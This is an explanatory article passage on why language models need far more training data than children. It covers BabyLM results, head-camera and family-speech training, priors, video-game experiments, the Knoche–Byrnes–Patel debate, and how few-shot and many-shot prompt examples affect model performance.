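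Another test, MSGS, shows which rule a model infers when its training examples fit two. The training data might label "The big dog barked" as 1 and "A dog barked" as 0. The label could depend on the word "the", a superficial rule, or on the presence of an adjective, a grammatical one. The test sentence "A big dog barked" has an adjective but no "the", so the model's label for it shows which rule it learned. Scores run from −1 for always following the superficial rule to 1 for always following the grammatical rule. ELC-BERT, trained on 100 million words, scored 0.47 and Llama 2 scored 0.26, but most entries in 2023 leaned towards the superficial rule. Models with that leaning need more examples to learn the grammatical rule.

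The type of text seems to affect models less than one would expect if they learned as children do. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. In another experiment, models trained on a corpus of mostly speech did better than those trained on Wikipedia, so Bazin and colleagues find no consistent pattern. They conclude that present models don't disprove the theory that children need some built-in knowledge of grammar, and that the models' failures don't prove it either.

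Small models do far worse on knowledge of the world than on grammar. The EWoK test describes a situation and checks whether the model gives a higher probability to a sentence that fits it than to one that doesn't. For example, if a piano is in front of Ali and he turns left, the piano is on his right. The 2025 BabyLM entries scored only a few points above the 50% expected from guessing. At that year's workshop, Askari and colleagues reported that models trained on 100 million words were well behind children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation.

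### Models trained on one family's speech

BabyLM gives every entrant much the same text, but children hear different amounts and kinds of speech. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained separate models on transcripts from 20 English-speaking families whose children, aged 6 to 36 months, had worn head cameras. They used GPT-2 and GPT-BERT in two sizes each and repeated every run with five sets of random starting weights.

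The families' transcripts range from about 1,000 to 725,000 tokens. The largest holds at most about six weeks of what a typical child hears, and all 20 together hold about five months' worth. The table shows the larger GPT-2's results. Zorro is a grammar test like BLiMP that uses only simple words.

| Training text | Tokens | Zorro | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family, average of 20 | 142,000 | 55% | 50% |
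| One family, the largest | 726,000 | 58% | 50% |
| All 20 families | 2.8 million | 67% | 50% |

Grammar scores improved with more text even at this scale, while scores on world knowledge stayed at chance. Drawing the text from more families did not help when the total stayed at about 730,000 tokens. Training on text from two families gave 60% on Zorro and training on text from all 20 gave 57%, a difference within the variation between runs.

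Feng and colleagues then measured 175 features of each family's speech, including variety of vocabulary, sentence structure and how the speakers took turns. The amount of text didn't fully explain which families' transcripts produced better models. A combination of word statistics and features of the conversation best predicted the models' scores, which broadly agrees with research on the kinds of speech that help children. With only 20 families and 175 features, though, some associations could be due to chance.

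They also trained models on up to 200 million words of parent-child conversations written by OpenAI's GPT-4. Scores for word meaning and world knowledge rose faster with this text than with the real transcripts. But GPT-4's text states much that a parent leaves unsaid because the child can see it, and it draws on what GPT-4 learned from its own enormous training set. The difference therefore doesn't show that parents' speech is poor teaching material.

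To compare the models with children, Feng and colleagues used vocabulary checklists that the parents filled in about every three months. From these they estimated the age at which half the children say each word, and checked whether it correlated with the models' average loss on that word. It did: words that the models predicted well from family speech tended to be words that children learn early. Because the ages are averages over many children, this doesn't show that a child whose family's speech trains a better model will learn to talk sooner.

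### Learning words from one child's camera

The models in *Baby Scale* were trained on transcripts without the video. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used both. Its recordings came from one Australian boy, who wore a head camera from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. It used 61 hours of video, around 1% of his waking time, with 37,500 transcribed utterances.

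One network turned each video frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for spoken words. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and the words came from the same moment, and less alike when they came from different ones. Since the boy was often looking at a ball when someone said "ball", the lists for that word and for pictures of balls gradually became more alike.

In the test, the model received a word and four frames from the boy's recordings and had to pick the matching frame. It was right 62% of the time across 22 words, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 67%. When Vong and colleagues shuffled which frames went with which words before training, accuracy fell almost to chance, so the model must have learned from the link between what the boy saw and what people said at the time.

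The model did much worse with pictures of objects on plain backgrounds, scoring 35% across 64 words, whereas a child of 25 months can use a new word for objects that look quite unlike the first example. The experiment shows that a model can learn the meanings of some everyday nouns by simple association, from a small part of one child's experience. It doesn't cover verbs, sentences or grammar.

### Using more computation on the same text

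BabyLM limits training words far more tightly than computation, which is why *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) uses it to study training with little data. The simplest way to use more computation on a small corpus is to train on it repeatedly. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that up to four passes over a text lower the loss almost as much as the same amount of fresh text. Further passes help less and less, and then not at all. Eventually the model overfits, meaning it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Masked models such as ELC-BERT can probably tolerate more repetition because the training program hides different tokens on each pass.

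In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how good a language model could get with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of text (about 150 million words, slightly more than a typical 18-year-old has heard). They first reduced overfitting by strengthening weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. A weight stays large only if the text keeps reinforcing it, so the model retains common patterns more readily than the wording of single sentences. The best setting was 30 times stronger than usual. With it, larger models kept improving on the same text instead of overfitting.

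They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Each model starts from different random weights and makes somewhat different mistakes. Suppose one model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.1. Their losses are 0.51 and 2.30, with a mean of 1.41. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.35, for a loss of 1.05. The loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the mean of the separate losses, and the gain is largest where the models disagree.

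Running many models for every answer takes a lot of computation, so Kim and colleagues used distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the group. Their distilled model was an eighth of the group's size and kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. Timiryasov and Tastet had tried this on a smaller scale in the first BabyLM challenge, where they distilled a group of models trained on 10 million words into a single model that scored higher than the models it imitated.

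Kim and colleagues estimate that all these methods together can get the same results from 200 million tokens as an ordinary recipe that also repeats its text would get from about five times as many. The exact figure, 5.17, is an extrapolation to unlimited numbers of ever larger models, and they expect it to hold for bigger datasets too. They report a larger saving, 17.5-fold, for an already pretrained model learning from additional mathematical text, but this counts only the additional data, so it can't be compared with a child's first years.

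A fivefold reduction in training data is small compared with the human advantage. Llama 3's developers trained it on 93,000 times as many words as a typical 18-year-old has heard, and a fifth of that is still more than 18,000 times as many. On a logarithmic scale, the reduction closes about a seventh of the gap. But a model clearly doesn't need trillions of tokens to learn the grammar that BLiMP tests.

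Kim and colleagues measured their saving mainly by loss on web text, and a lower loss may not improve every skill equally. In BabyLM's 2024 edition, entrants could train on their text as many times as they liked, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* reports a strong relationship between computation and average score. But the models that came within a few points of human scores on BLiMP scored close to chance on questions about the everyday world.

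## Why people may need fewer examples

People may need fewer examples because they start with better expectations than a network does and then learn in much the same way, or because they get more out of each example. This became a public dispute in 2026. In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Samuel Knoche argued that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons and from networks that are much smaller than a brain. Dwarkesh Patel and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, think the brain learns in a way that current training methods do not reproduce.

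### Priors from evolution

A good prior saves examples by making most of the wrong answers unlikely in advance. Suppose a learner has to find the right rule among a million candidates, and each example eliminates half of the wrong ones that remain. With no initial preference, the learner needs about 20 examples, because 2^20 is about a million. If its prior already gives the right rule a probability of one in eight, it needs about 3. The number of examples is roughly

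n = log₂(1/p)

where p is the prior probability of the right rule. This is the best case, in which the learner can check every candidate against every example. Training changes a network's weights a little at a time, so a network usually needs many more.

Evolution could have given people a prior like this, but the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained model. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold about 750 megabytes. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts it at 3 gigabytes, counting one byte per letter, and points out that only 1 to 2% of it codes for proteins. A model with 5 trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times as much as 750 megabytes. The genome also can't list the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections, since even one bit for each would take more than 12 terabytes.

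Even a short prior can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Patel suggests that evolution found good hyperparameters (settings of the learning process, such as how much each example changes the connections) and good loss functions, which determine what the brain learns to do well. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist he interviewed, thinks the loss functions matter more. Curiosity, for instance, might take little genetic information to specify but lead a child to thousands of useful experiences. Knoche mentions game-playing programs that earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. They beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a set of Atari games, including some where rewards are very hard to find. Knoche adds that Byrnes seems to doubt that inborn rewards explain much of the gap.

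Knoche also describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026) in which a network first learned to predict patterns that simple random rules produced on a grid. It then learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a network trained from scratch, and did better than one that had started with ten times as much web text. A short program can generate such patterns, so a genome might be able to encode something equivalent, but the speedup is tiny compared with the human advantage.

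In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), McCoy and Griffiths gave a network a prior for language. They used artificial languages, each a set of strings that follow a rule such as "an A, then one or more Cs, then an F or a B". A program generated the rules, favoring short ones. In each of 25,000 rounds, a copy of the network trained on strings from one of these languages, and the researchers measured its errors on other strings from that language. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would learn the language better.

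On 56 languages that were new to it, the prepared network learned from almost as few strings as a Bayesian program, which weighs candidate rules by their prior probability and by how well they fit the examples. An identical network without the preparation needed about ten times as many strings.

The benefit was much smaller on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children. The prepared network's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) was 19.67, compared with 19.75 for the ordinary one, a difference in loss of 0.004. With about 270,000 words and a small network, the perplexities were 51.2 and 57.4, a difference in loss of 0.11. McCoy and Griffiths expected priors to matter more when text is scarce, and they suspect that a large network needs a lot of English before it can use a prior from ten-letter artificial languages. The preparation also worked less well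 on transformers, the design behind today's language models, than on the older type of network they used.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that McCoy and Griffiths gave their network a favourable starting point, not a prior, because they changed only its starting weights, whereas a true prior keeps influencing the learner throughout training. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on each language after 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues continued for about 50 more, the network got worse on new strings, most clearly in languages where few of the test strings had appeared in training.

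They also objected to the scoring, which used only the 25 most common strings in each language. In one language, every string consists of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As, the network ended strings in the right place when they had up to 38 As and failed on all longer strings. With 100,000 training strings, the limit rose only to 45. The Bayesian program had found the rule and could apply it at any length.

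A favourable starting point still saves examples, so the tenfold saving holds for common strings, but it doesn't show that the network found the rules. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) concludes that this kind of preparation gives a network reusable mechanisms, such as a counter. Preparing a network on one well-chosen language could help as much as preparing it on 5,000.

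### Disguised video games

Adults also have years of experience, and an experiment with video games shows how much they depend on it. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then changed how the game looked or how the player moved, but kept the layout and goal. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the aim.

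| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders shown as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space patterned to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Patterned empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
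| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues disguised together | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone picked up the key before going to the door. When the key and door both looked like plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. When all the cues were disguised, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay, and the 20-minute average may therefore understate the difficulty.

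To test whether disguising a game makes it harder for any learner to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game, since the main one was too hard for it. Replacing the familiar pictures raised the number of key presses people needed from 3,000 to 6,500, but the program needed about 4 million either way. Hiding the objects or disguising the empty space also made no significant difference to the program. It did need nearly twice as many attempts when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attributed this to the design of its network, which treats similar-looking parts of an image similarly.

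Familiar cues probably don't explain the whole human advantage. In the smaller game, the program needed about 1,300 times as many key presses as people did. If disguising all the cues had slowed people elevenfold, as it did in the main game, they would still have been about 120 times faster than the program. A better learning algorithm can't explain all of that remaining lead, because the players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals. Rotating gravity or reversing the keys raised the time people took in the main game to about 3 minutes.

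Familiar cues can also mislead people. In another game, 30 people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, approached the question from the other side, by giving a program some of the knowledge that people bring to a game. Their program, EMPA, starts with the concepts of objects, physical contact, agents and goals. It watches what happens, works out which rules best explain it, and plans moves by simulating them. The researchers compared it with 300 people on 90 simple games, using this measure of efficiency:

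κ = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the games. A standard reinforcement learning network that started without such concepts was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as a typical person, while the network took 250,000 steps to finish two and never finished the rest.

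A program with the right concepts can therefore learn a simple game about as fast as people do, using ordinary Bayesian inference. However, EMPA received a list of the objects and their positions, whereas people had to pick them out of a picture. It also described its candidate rules in the same language the games were written in, so the right answer was always among the candidates. With ten types of object there are about 3.6 × 10^37 possible games. By the formula for n, about 125 well-chosen yes-or-no observations would identify any one of them, and people usually finish a game within 1,000 steps. People learning to drive or speak have no such list of possible rules.

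### Sight, hearing and touch

Children often hear a word while looking at or touching what it refers to. Knoche gives the example of a child who hears "zebra" while someone points at one. The child can already tell animals from their surroundings and only has to attach a name, while a model trained on text has to infer what a zebra is from the words around it. Vong and colleagues trained a model on one boy's head-camera recordings, and it learned some everyday nouns by matching words with what was in view.

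The amount of data people receive through their senses probably doesn't explain why they need fewer examples. If it did, people born blind should be at a severe disadvantage. Byrnes estimates that sight provides more than 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain, yet he observes that blind and deafblind people are about as capable as everyone else, except at tasks that depend on the missing sense. By comparison, under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, removing 99% of a language model's training text would multiply the data term of its loss by 3.6.

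Deafness also reduces the amount of language a person receives. A deaf child has to watch someone to follow their signing and can't overhear a conversation in the next room. Patel argues that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than the 200 million words he estimates for a hearing adult, but have the same general intelligence. In the essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the pseudonymous AI writer Gwern makes a more limited claim, that deaf and blind people do worse on language tasks but often have normal reasoning ability.

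These cases are evidence against the amount of sensory data being the main reason people need fewer examples, but they are much weaker evidence against the link between words and things. A blind child still feels a cup, hears it touch the table and drinks from it while a parent says "cup", and a deafblind child can feel a sign and the object together. The argument is also about what people can do as adults, and a sense could make early learning faster without changing what they eventually achieve.

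Results from machine learning so far give little support for a large effect from adding other kinds of data to text. Gwern notes that training on images as well as text has not changed the exponents of scaling laws much, and that training on robot data has not made models better at other tasks. But those models mostly receive data that people chose for them, while a child has some control over what they experience next.

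### Curiosity and teaching

A learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose a learner wants to find a metal's melting point, which is between 0 and 1,000 degrees. With examples at random temperatures, it needs about 1,000 of them to find the answer to within a degree or two. If it chooses the temperatures, it can try 500 first, then 250 if the metal melted or 750 if it didn't, and reach the same precision in about ten examples.

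Caroline Rowland and colleagues gave curiosity a central place in their 2025 account of how children learn language, which the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics summarises in *Brains over Bots* (2025). As children learn to crawl, point and take part in conversations, they create new opportunities to learn. A baby who points at a dog may prompt a parent to name it just when the baby wants to know, and a parent who hears a mistake can respond to it. The account draws on evidence from several fields, but it does not measure how many fewer words children need to hear because they point or ask.

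EMPA offers more direct evidence that choosing examples matters. It plans ways to bring together objects it has not yet seen touch, because it learns most about the rules from those collisions. When Tsividis and colleagues made it explore at random, it failed badly on games that required several steps in the right order, even though it still had the same prior concepts.

Children's choices often look less efficient. Gwern points out that children watch the same video hundreds of times and that their exploration of a new game or computer seems largely random. Watching a video again may still teach a child something, but it is much less efficient than halving the range of temperatures at every step.

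Reinforcement learning also gives models feedback on their own attempts. According to Patel, a model typically makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task in this training, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. In BabyLM's 2025 contest, a small model barely improved when a teacher model scored its stories. Those scores give a learner much less information than a parent's reply, because a single number doesn't identify which word was wrong.

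### Replay and imagined practice

A learner can reuse an experience by remembering it or by imagining the result of a different action. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, by Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), suggests that people may do some of this while dreaming or resting quietly. A person who has learned how a video game works can also switch to a new goal, such as losing as quickly as possible, with little extra practice.

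EfficientZero V2 (2024) is a program that learns games in a similar way. It has three main parts:

1. From the screen, a network forms an internal description of the game and learns to predict how each action will change it and what reward will follow.
2. Before a move, the program tries out a small set of actions inside this learned model and spends most of its remaining effort on the promising ones.
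3. It returns to old recordings of its play and analyses them again with its improved network, which gives it better targets to learn from.

In a standard test, EfficientZero V2 played each of 26 Atari games for 100,000 steps, or about two hours. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human benchmark gets 1. The program's median score was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43, although a few very high scores pulled up the mean. It beat the human benchmark on 15 games. It scored 62,000 on Asterix, where the human score is 8,500, but 100 on Private Eye, where people score about 70,000. Private Eye seldom gives rewards and requires long searches, so a program without prior knowledge gets little feedback on what to try.

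Two hours is far less than the tens or hundreds of hours that older programs needed, so imagined practice can replace much real experience. Byrnes objects that imagined practice is still practice. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, played about 40 million games against itself. Even if later work showed that it needed only 100 games with a real board to learn the rules and could play the rest inside its own model, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how it learns.

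The objection is sound if the aim is to explain why people need fewer examples. A person who replays an argument in their head pays less attention to their surroundings, so Byrnes thinks rehearsal replaces sensory data more than it adds to it. Even eight hours of rehearsal at normal speed every night would add only 50% to the practice from sixteen waking hours. Replay could explain a thousandfold advantage only if the brain ran it far faster than real time, probably without the person noticing, which Byrnes finds implausible. But for a developer with plenty of computers and little data, imagined practice can reduce the amount of real data needed.

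### The size of the brain

Larger networks learn more from the same text, and the brain may be larger than any model. Knoche puts the number of connections between the brain's neurons at about 150 trillion, roughly fifteen times his guess for the number of weights in one of the largest current models. Equating a connection with a weight is crude, because a connection may do more than a weight, or much of its activity may have no bearing on what a person learns.

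Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, even making a leading model infinitely large would cut the text it needs by less than a factor of ten. Gwern thinks size could still help explain why people need fewer examples. He proposes that the brain is a huge network that learns from little data by making large changes after each example, so it remembers few details but finds more general solutions. The scaling law can't rule this out because it was fitted to models trained differently. Gwern rates the proposal "unlikely", and nobody has tested it at the size he has in mind. The closest evidence is Kim and colleagues' estimate that stronger weight decay and averaging reduce the data needed roughly fivefold.

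Some facts about brains fit poorly with an explanation based on size alone. Gwern notes that brain volume has only a modest effect on human intelligence and that children can recover surprisingly well after surgeons remove half of the brain. Ravens and parrots also behave in complex ways despite their small brains. These facts don't rule out a threshold size, but they suggest that a fifteenfold difference in connections would not by itself produce a thousandfold difference in learning.

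### A better learning algorithm

Training programs use backpropagation, which works backwards through a network to find how each weight contributed to the loss. The brain almost certainly uses a different method, because backpropagation requires exact signals to travel back through every layer. The brain's method might extract more from each example. But Gwern reports that the biologically realistic learning rules researchers have proposed since 1949 all perform worse than backpropagation or at best about as well. He also cites evidence that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, so if it has a special algorithm, other primates probably have it too.

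The case for a missing algorithm therefore rests mostly on what current algorithms can't do. Patel's main example is how much teaching it takes to add a skill to a pretrained model. If pretraining makes up for evolution and childhood, the model should learn new skills with about as little teaching as an educated adult. Yet AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, while a programmer can learn another programming language with far less help.

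This is a strong objection to the view that priors explain everything, but the payments show what developers choose to buy, which may be more than a model needs. Developers want a model to do a job reliably for millions of users in many different situations, and a person who has just learned a language can't do that either. Pretraining may also leave gaps in the prior that a child fills by handling objects and dealing with people. In that case, developers would be buying extra text, at high cost, to make up for the missing experience.

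Driving is the other main example. Patel says a teenager learns with about 20 hours of practice, and that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier life. Sixteen years is about 93,000 waking hours. Knoche says Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times the teenager's waking hours, which is within Patel's range. At the same speed, Waymo's 200 million miles on public roads are only about 70 times the teenager's waking hours, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Neither total shows how much of the driving the companies used for training, or how much they needed.

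Knoche thinks the small computer in the car explains much of the difference. A small network needs more data than a large one to reach the same performance. Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each, and a brain has over 4,000 times as many connections. He also points out that both companies already train their software in learned simulations, so a lack of imagined practice can't be the problem.

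Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of driving lessons with a company's whole training set is unfair. He proposes instead giving any existing general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of games, videos, books and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours in a real car. He says no present algorithm would learn to drive as well as a person. If one could, companies would have used it, because it would be far easier than what they have done.

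Knoche replied that such a model might be too big for a car, and accepted that developers still lack some ideas for learning from continuous experience. He gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with modest improvements and about two years of varied driving, could match a human driver. Two years of nonstop driving, if that is what he means, would be nearly 600 times Byrnes's 30 hours but only about a fifth of the teenager's waking life. His estimate is therefore about total data, and even if it proved right, it would not answer Patel's question about how much more data an extra skill takes.

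### What would settle the dispute

Patel and Knoche make different predictions about how models will learn skills that were absent from their training. If priors explain most of the gap between people and models, then as pretraining improves, models should need fewer examples of such a skill, eventually about as many as an educated adult. If the learning algorithm explains most of it, a large gap should remain however broad the pretraining is. A fair test would use skills new to both the people and the model, and count every practice attempt as well as every worked example.

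Researchers could also test this by disguising games so that people can use less of what they already know. Dubey and colleagues compared people with a 2018 program that learned without planning, but the human players could still use their knowledge of gravity and the controls. A new experiment could disguise those too and give the same games to a program like EfficientZero V2. If people lost their lead, their advantage in the original games probably came mostly from prior knowledge. If they stayed far ahead, that would point to better exploration or a better learning algorithm, although people can never forget everything they know about games.

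A developer could test the role of size by training networks with trillions of weights on a few hundred million words, using methods designed for scarce data. If this reduced the text needed by a factor of a hundred or more, it would show that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is a poor guide to large networks trained on little text. If the reduction stayed below a factor of ten, it would count against Knoche's emphasis on size.

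Knoche and Byrnes also disagree about computation. Knoche expects most methods that need fewer examples to use more computation on each one, as EfficientZero V2 does. Byrnes guesses that the right algorithm could train a system with human-level abilities from scratch on a single consumer graphics card. Knoche thinks this would take at least a thousand times the computation the best such card can provide. A method that greatly reduced both data and computation would be strong evidence for Byrnes's view, while one that saved data only by using far more computation would fit Knoche's better.

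## What examples in a prompt achieve

In one test of in-context learning, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 words with stray symbols between the letters and asked it to recover the originals. A prompt for this task might look like this:

```
Remove the extra symbols to recover the word.

s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
l/a.d d!e r = ladder
t.r/u!m p e/t = trumpet
k!e t.t/l e =
```

If the model has picked up the pattern, it continues the text with "kettle". The prompt is called few-shot and contains an instruction, three worked examples and a question. "Few-shot" usually covers anything from two examples to about a hundred, and "many-shot" means hundreds or thousands. GPT-3 recovered 8% of 10,000 words of this kind with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred.

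### What GPT-3 gained from examples

In 2020, developers usually adapted a model to a new task by fine-tuning it on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues instead gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples for most tasks, as many as fit in its 2,048-token prompt. The table shows some of their results. They graded translations with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording matches a human translation.

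| Task | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64% | 68% | 71% |
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 14% | 25% | 42% |
| French to English, BLEU | 21 | 34 | 39 |
| English to French, BLEU | 25 | 28 | 33 |
| Adding two four-digit numbers | 4% | 14% | 26% |
| Multiplying two two-digit numbers | 20% | 27% | 29% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (Winograd) | 88% | 90% | 89% |

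For French to English, a single example produced more than two thirds of the total gain. One translated sentence can't teach French, so GPT-3 must have learned the language in pretraining, and the example mostly made clear what it should write. The same is probably true of the factual questions, since the examples don't contain the answers. Brown and colleagues suggest that examples helped so much more on WebQuestions than on TriviaQA because the WebQuestions questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training text.

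GPT-3's improvement on the puzzles with stray symbols looks more like real learning. It had probably never seen such artificial puzzles, and it could rarely solve them from the instruction alone. But examples didn't help with every unfamiliar task. Even with a hundred examples, GPT-3 could almost never restore a reversed word to its correct spelling.

Brown and colleagues also tested seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters. Averaged over 42 tests, scores rose with model size, and rose faster when the prompt contained examples. In one test, the model had to supply the last word of a passage. Several examples in a fill-in-the-blank format raised GPT-3's score from 76% to 86% but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20 points. Models of every size scored lower with a single example in that format than with none, perhaps because one example wasn't enough to reveal the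 pattern.

Examples did not make up for a model's smaller size. Given examples, a model with 13 billion parameters got about half of two-digit additions and subtractions right, while GPT-3 got nearly all of them. GPT-3 did better at arithmetic with no examples than any of the smaller models did with them.

### Format, answers and rules

Suppose a prompt contains two labelled film reviews, "A joy from start to finish = positive" and "I left halfway through = negative", followed by a review with no label. The examples show the model that each review is followed by an equals sign and a one-word label. They also show that the only labels are "positive" and "negative", that the inputs are short film reviews, and that praise is labelled "positive".

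A model may be able to do a task but fail because it misidentifies the format. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the opening of a news article, it often treated the text as a tweet and wrote replies. After they added three complete articles to the prompt, GPT-3 reliably wrote news articles.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) tested how much the rule linking inputs to labels matters by giving the examples random labels, so that "A joy from start to finish" might be marked "negative". Accuracy fell only slightly on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The set of possible answers, the kind of input and the format all mattered more. Even random English words worked much better as labels than no labels, because they kept the format.

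A model can ignore random labels and rely on what it learned about praise and criticism in training. Reversed labels are a harder test because they follow a consistent rule that contradicts that training. Scored against the correct labels, a model that classifies 90% of reviews correctly without examples would still get 90% if it ignored the reversed labels in its prompt, but 10% if it reversed all its answers to match them.

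Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed a growing share of the labels in their prompts. In many families of models, the large ones lost accuracy as more labels were reversed, while the small ones didn't. But on one set of sentences, labelled subjective or objective, reversed labels lowered the accuracy of every model, for reasons Wei and colleagues could not explain.

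*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found the same sensitivity in LLaMA and Falcon, two openly available model families. When these models could do a task with correct labels, reversing the labels usually made them significantly less accurate. Min and colleagues' result therefore shows that a model can do well on a familiar task without the rule in its examples, not that models ignore the rule. A model that relied heavily on the labels would also be less accurate with random ones, so the result probably applies less to large models than to small ones.

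Following the examples can make a model's answers worse when the examples contain mistakes. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the label test with 16 examples per prompt, on models with and without training to follow instructions. In both groups, wrong labels misled larger models more easily than smaller ones.

### Hundreds or thousands of examples

GPT-3's prompt had room for about 40 examples of 50 tokens each. Later models such as GPT-4o accept up to 128,000 tokens, enough for about 2,500 examples of that length. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) were among the first to fill prompts this long with examples. According to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), Agarwal's group and others found that models can do substantially better on various tasks with hundreds or thousands of examples than with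 a few.

The gains eventually stop. *AdapShot* (2026) tested small models with up to 1,024 examples. On OpenBookQA (a set of science questions), Llama 3.1 8B scored 76% with 256 examples and 73% with 512, and with 1,024 the computer ran out of memory. Qwen2.5 7B did best on most tasks with 256 to 512 examples. On a test of whether a passage answers a question, it peaked at 78% with 256 and then slowly declined. Llama's three-point drop could partly reflect which examples were added, but neither model was still improving.

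Some tasks hardly benefit from examples. When *AdapShot* tested how well Llama 3.1 8B could judge whether sentences were grammatical, the model's accuracy stayed between 50% and 60% however many examples the prompt contained. Llama 3.2 3B scored only 23% on TriviaQA with 1,024 examples, whereas GPT-3, with almost sixty times as many parameters, had scored 64% with none. The two tests may have been run somewhat differently, but a thousand trivia questions with their answers clearly can't supply the fact needed to answer the next one.

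Examples can help a great deal with specialised tasks. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025) tested models on questions about materials science images. On one difficult set, 16 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 52% to 74%, but the same method made Qwen2.5-VL-32B considerably worse.

### Models that do better without examples

GPT-3 was trained only to continue text, so examples were often the clearest way to show it what to do. Developers now fine-tune models to follow instructions, and a plain request is usually enough to specify the format and the possible answers. They also use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. A few solved problems in the prompt help these models less and can make them perform worse.

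*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) gave strong models eight worked examples with the reasoning written out, and tried several ways of choosing them. In most tests the models did as well or better with no examples. Examples helped slightly with a few combinations of model, selection method and number of examples, but overall the examples seemed mainly to show the model how to lay out its answer.

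*Absurd World* (2026) found that examples in a prompt can lower some models' accuracy on problems set in strange versions of the real world. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved every problem without examples but only 88% to 98% with a few examples, depending on the world's rules. Under one set of rules, examples lowered the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, from 89% to 67%. Qwen2.5 72B stayed above 96% under every set of rules.

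In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), worked solutions taken from existing datasets significantly lowered the scores of reasoning models. For the most advanced model, even model-written examples were worse than none. The paper attributes the harm to distraction. A model that reads worked solutions also has to match their style and format and work out how they bear on the new problem. That extra work is worthwhile if the solutions teach the model something, but a reasoning model can already work through a problem. Researchers who still use few-shot prompts as the baseline may therefore underestimate current models and make a new method look better than it is.

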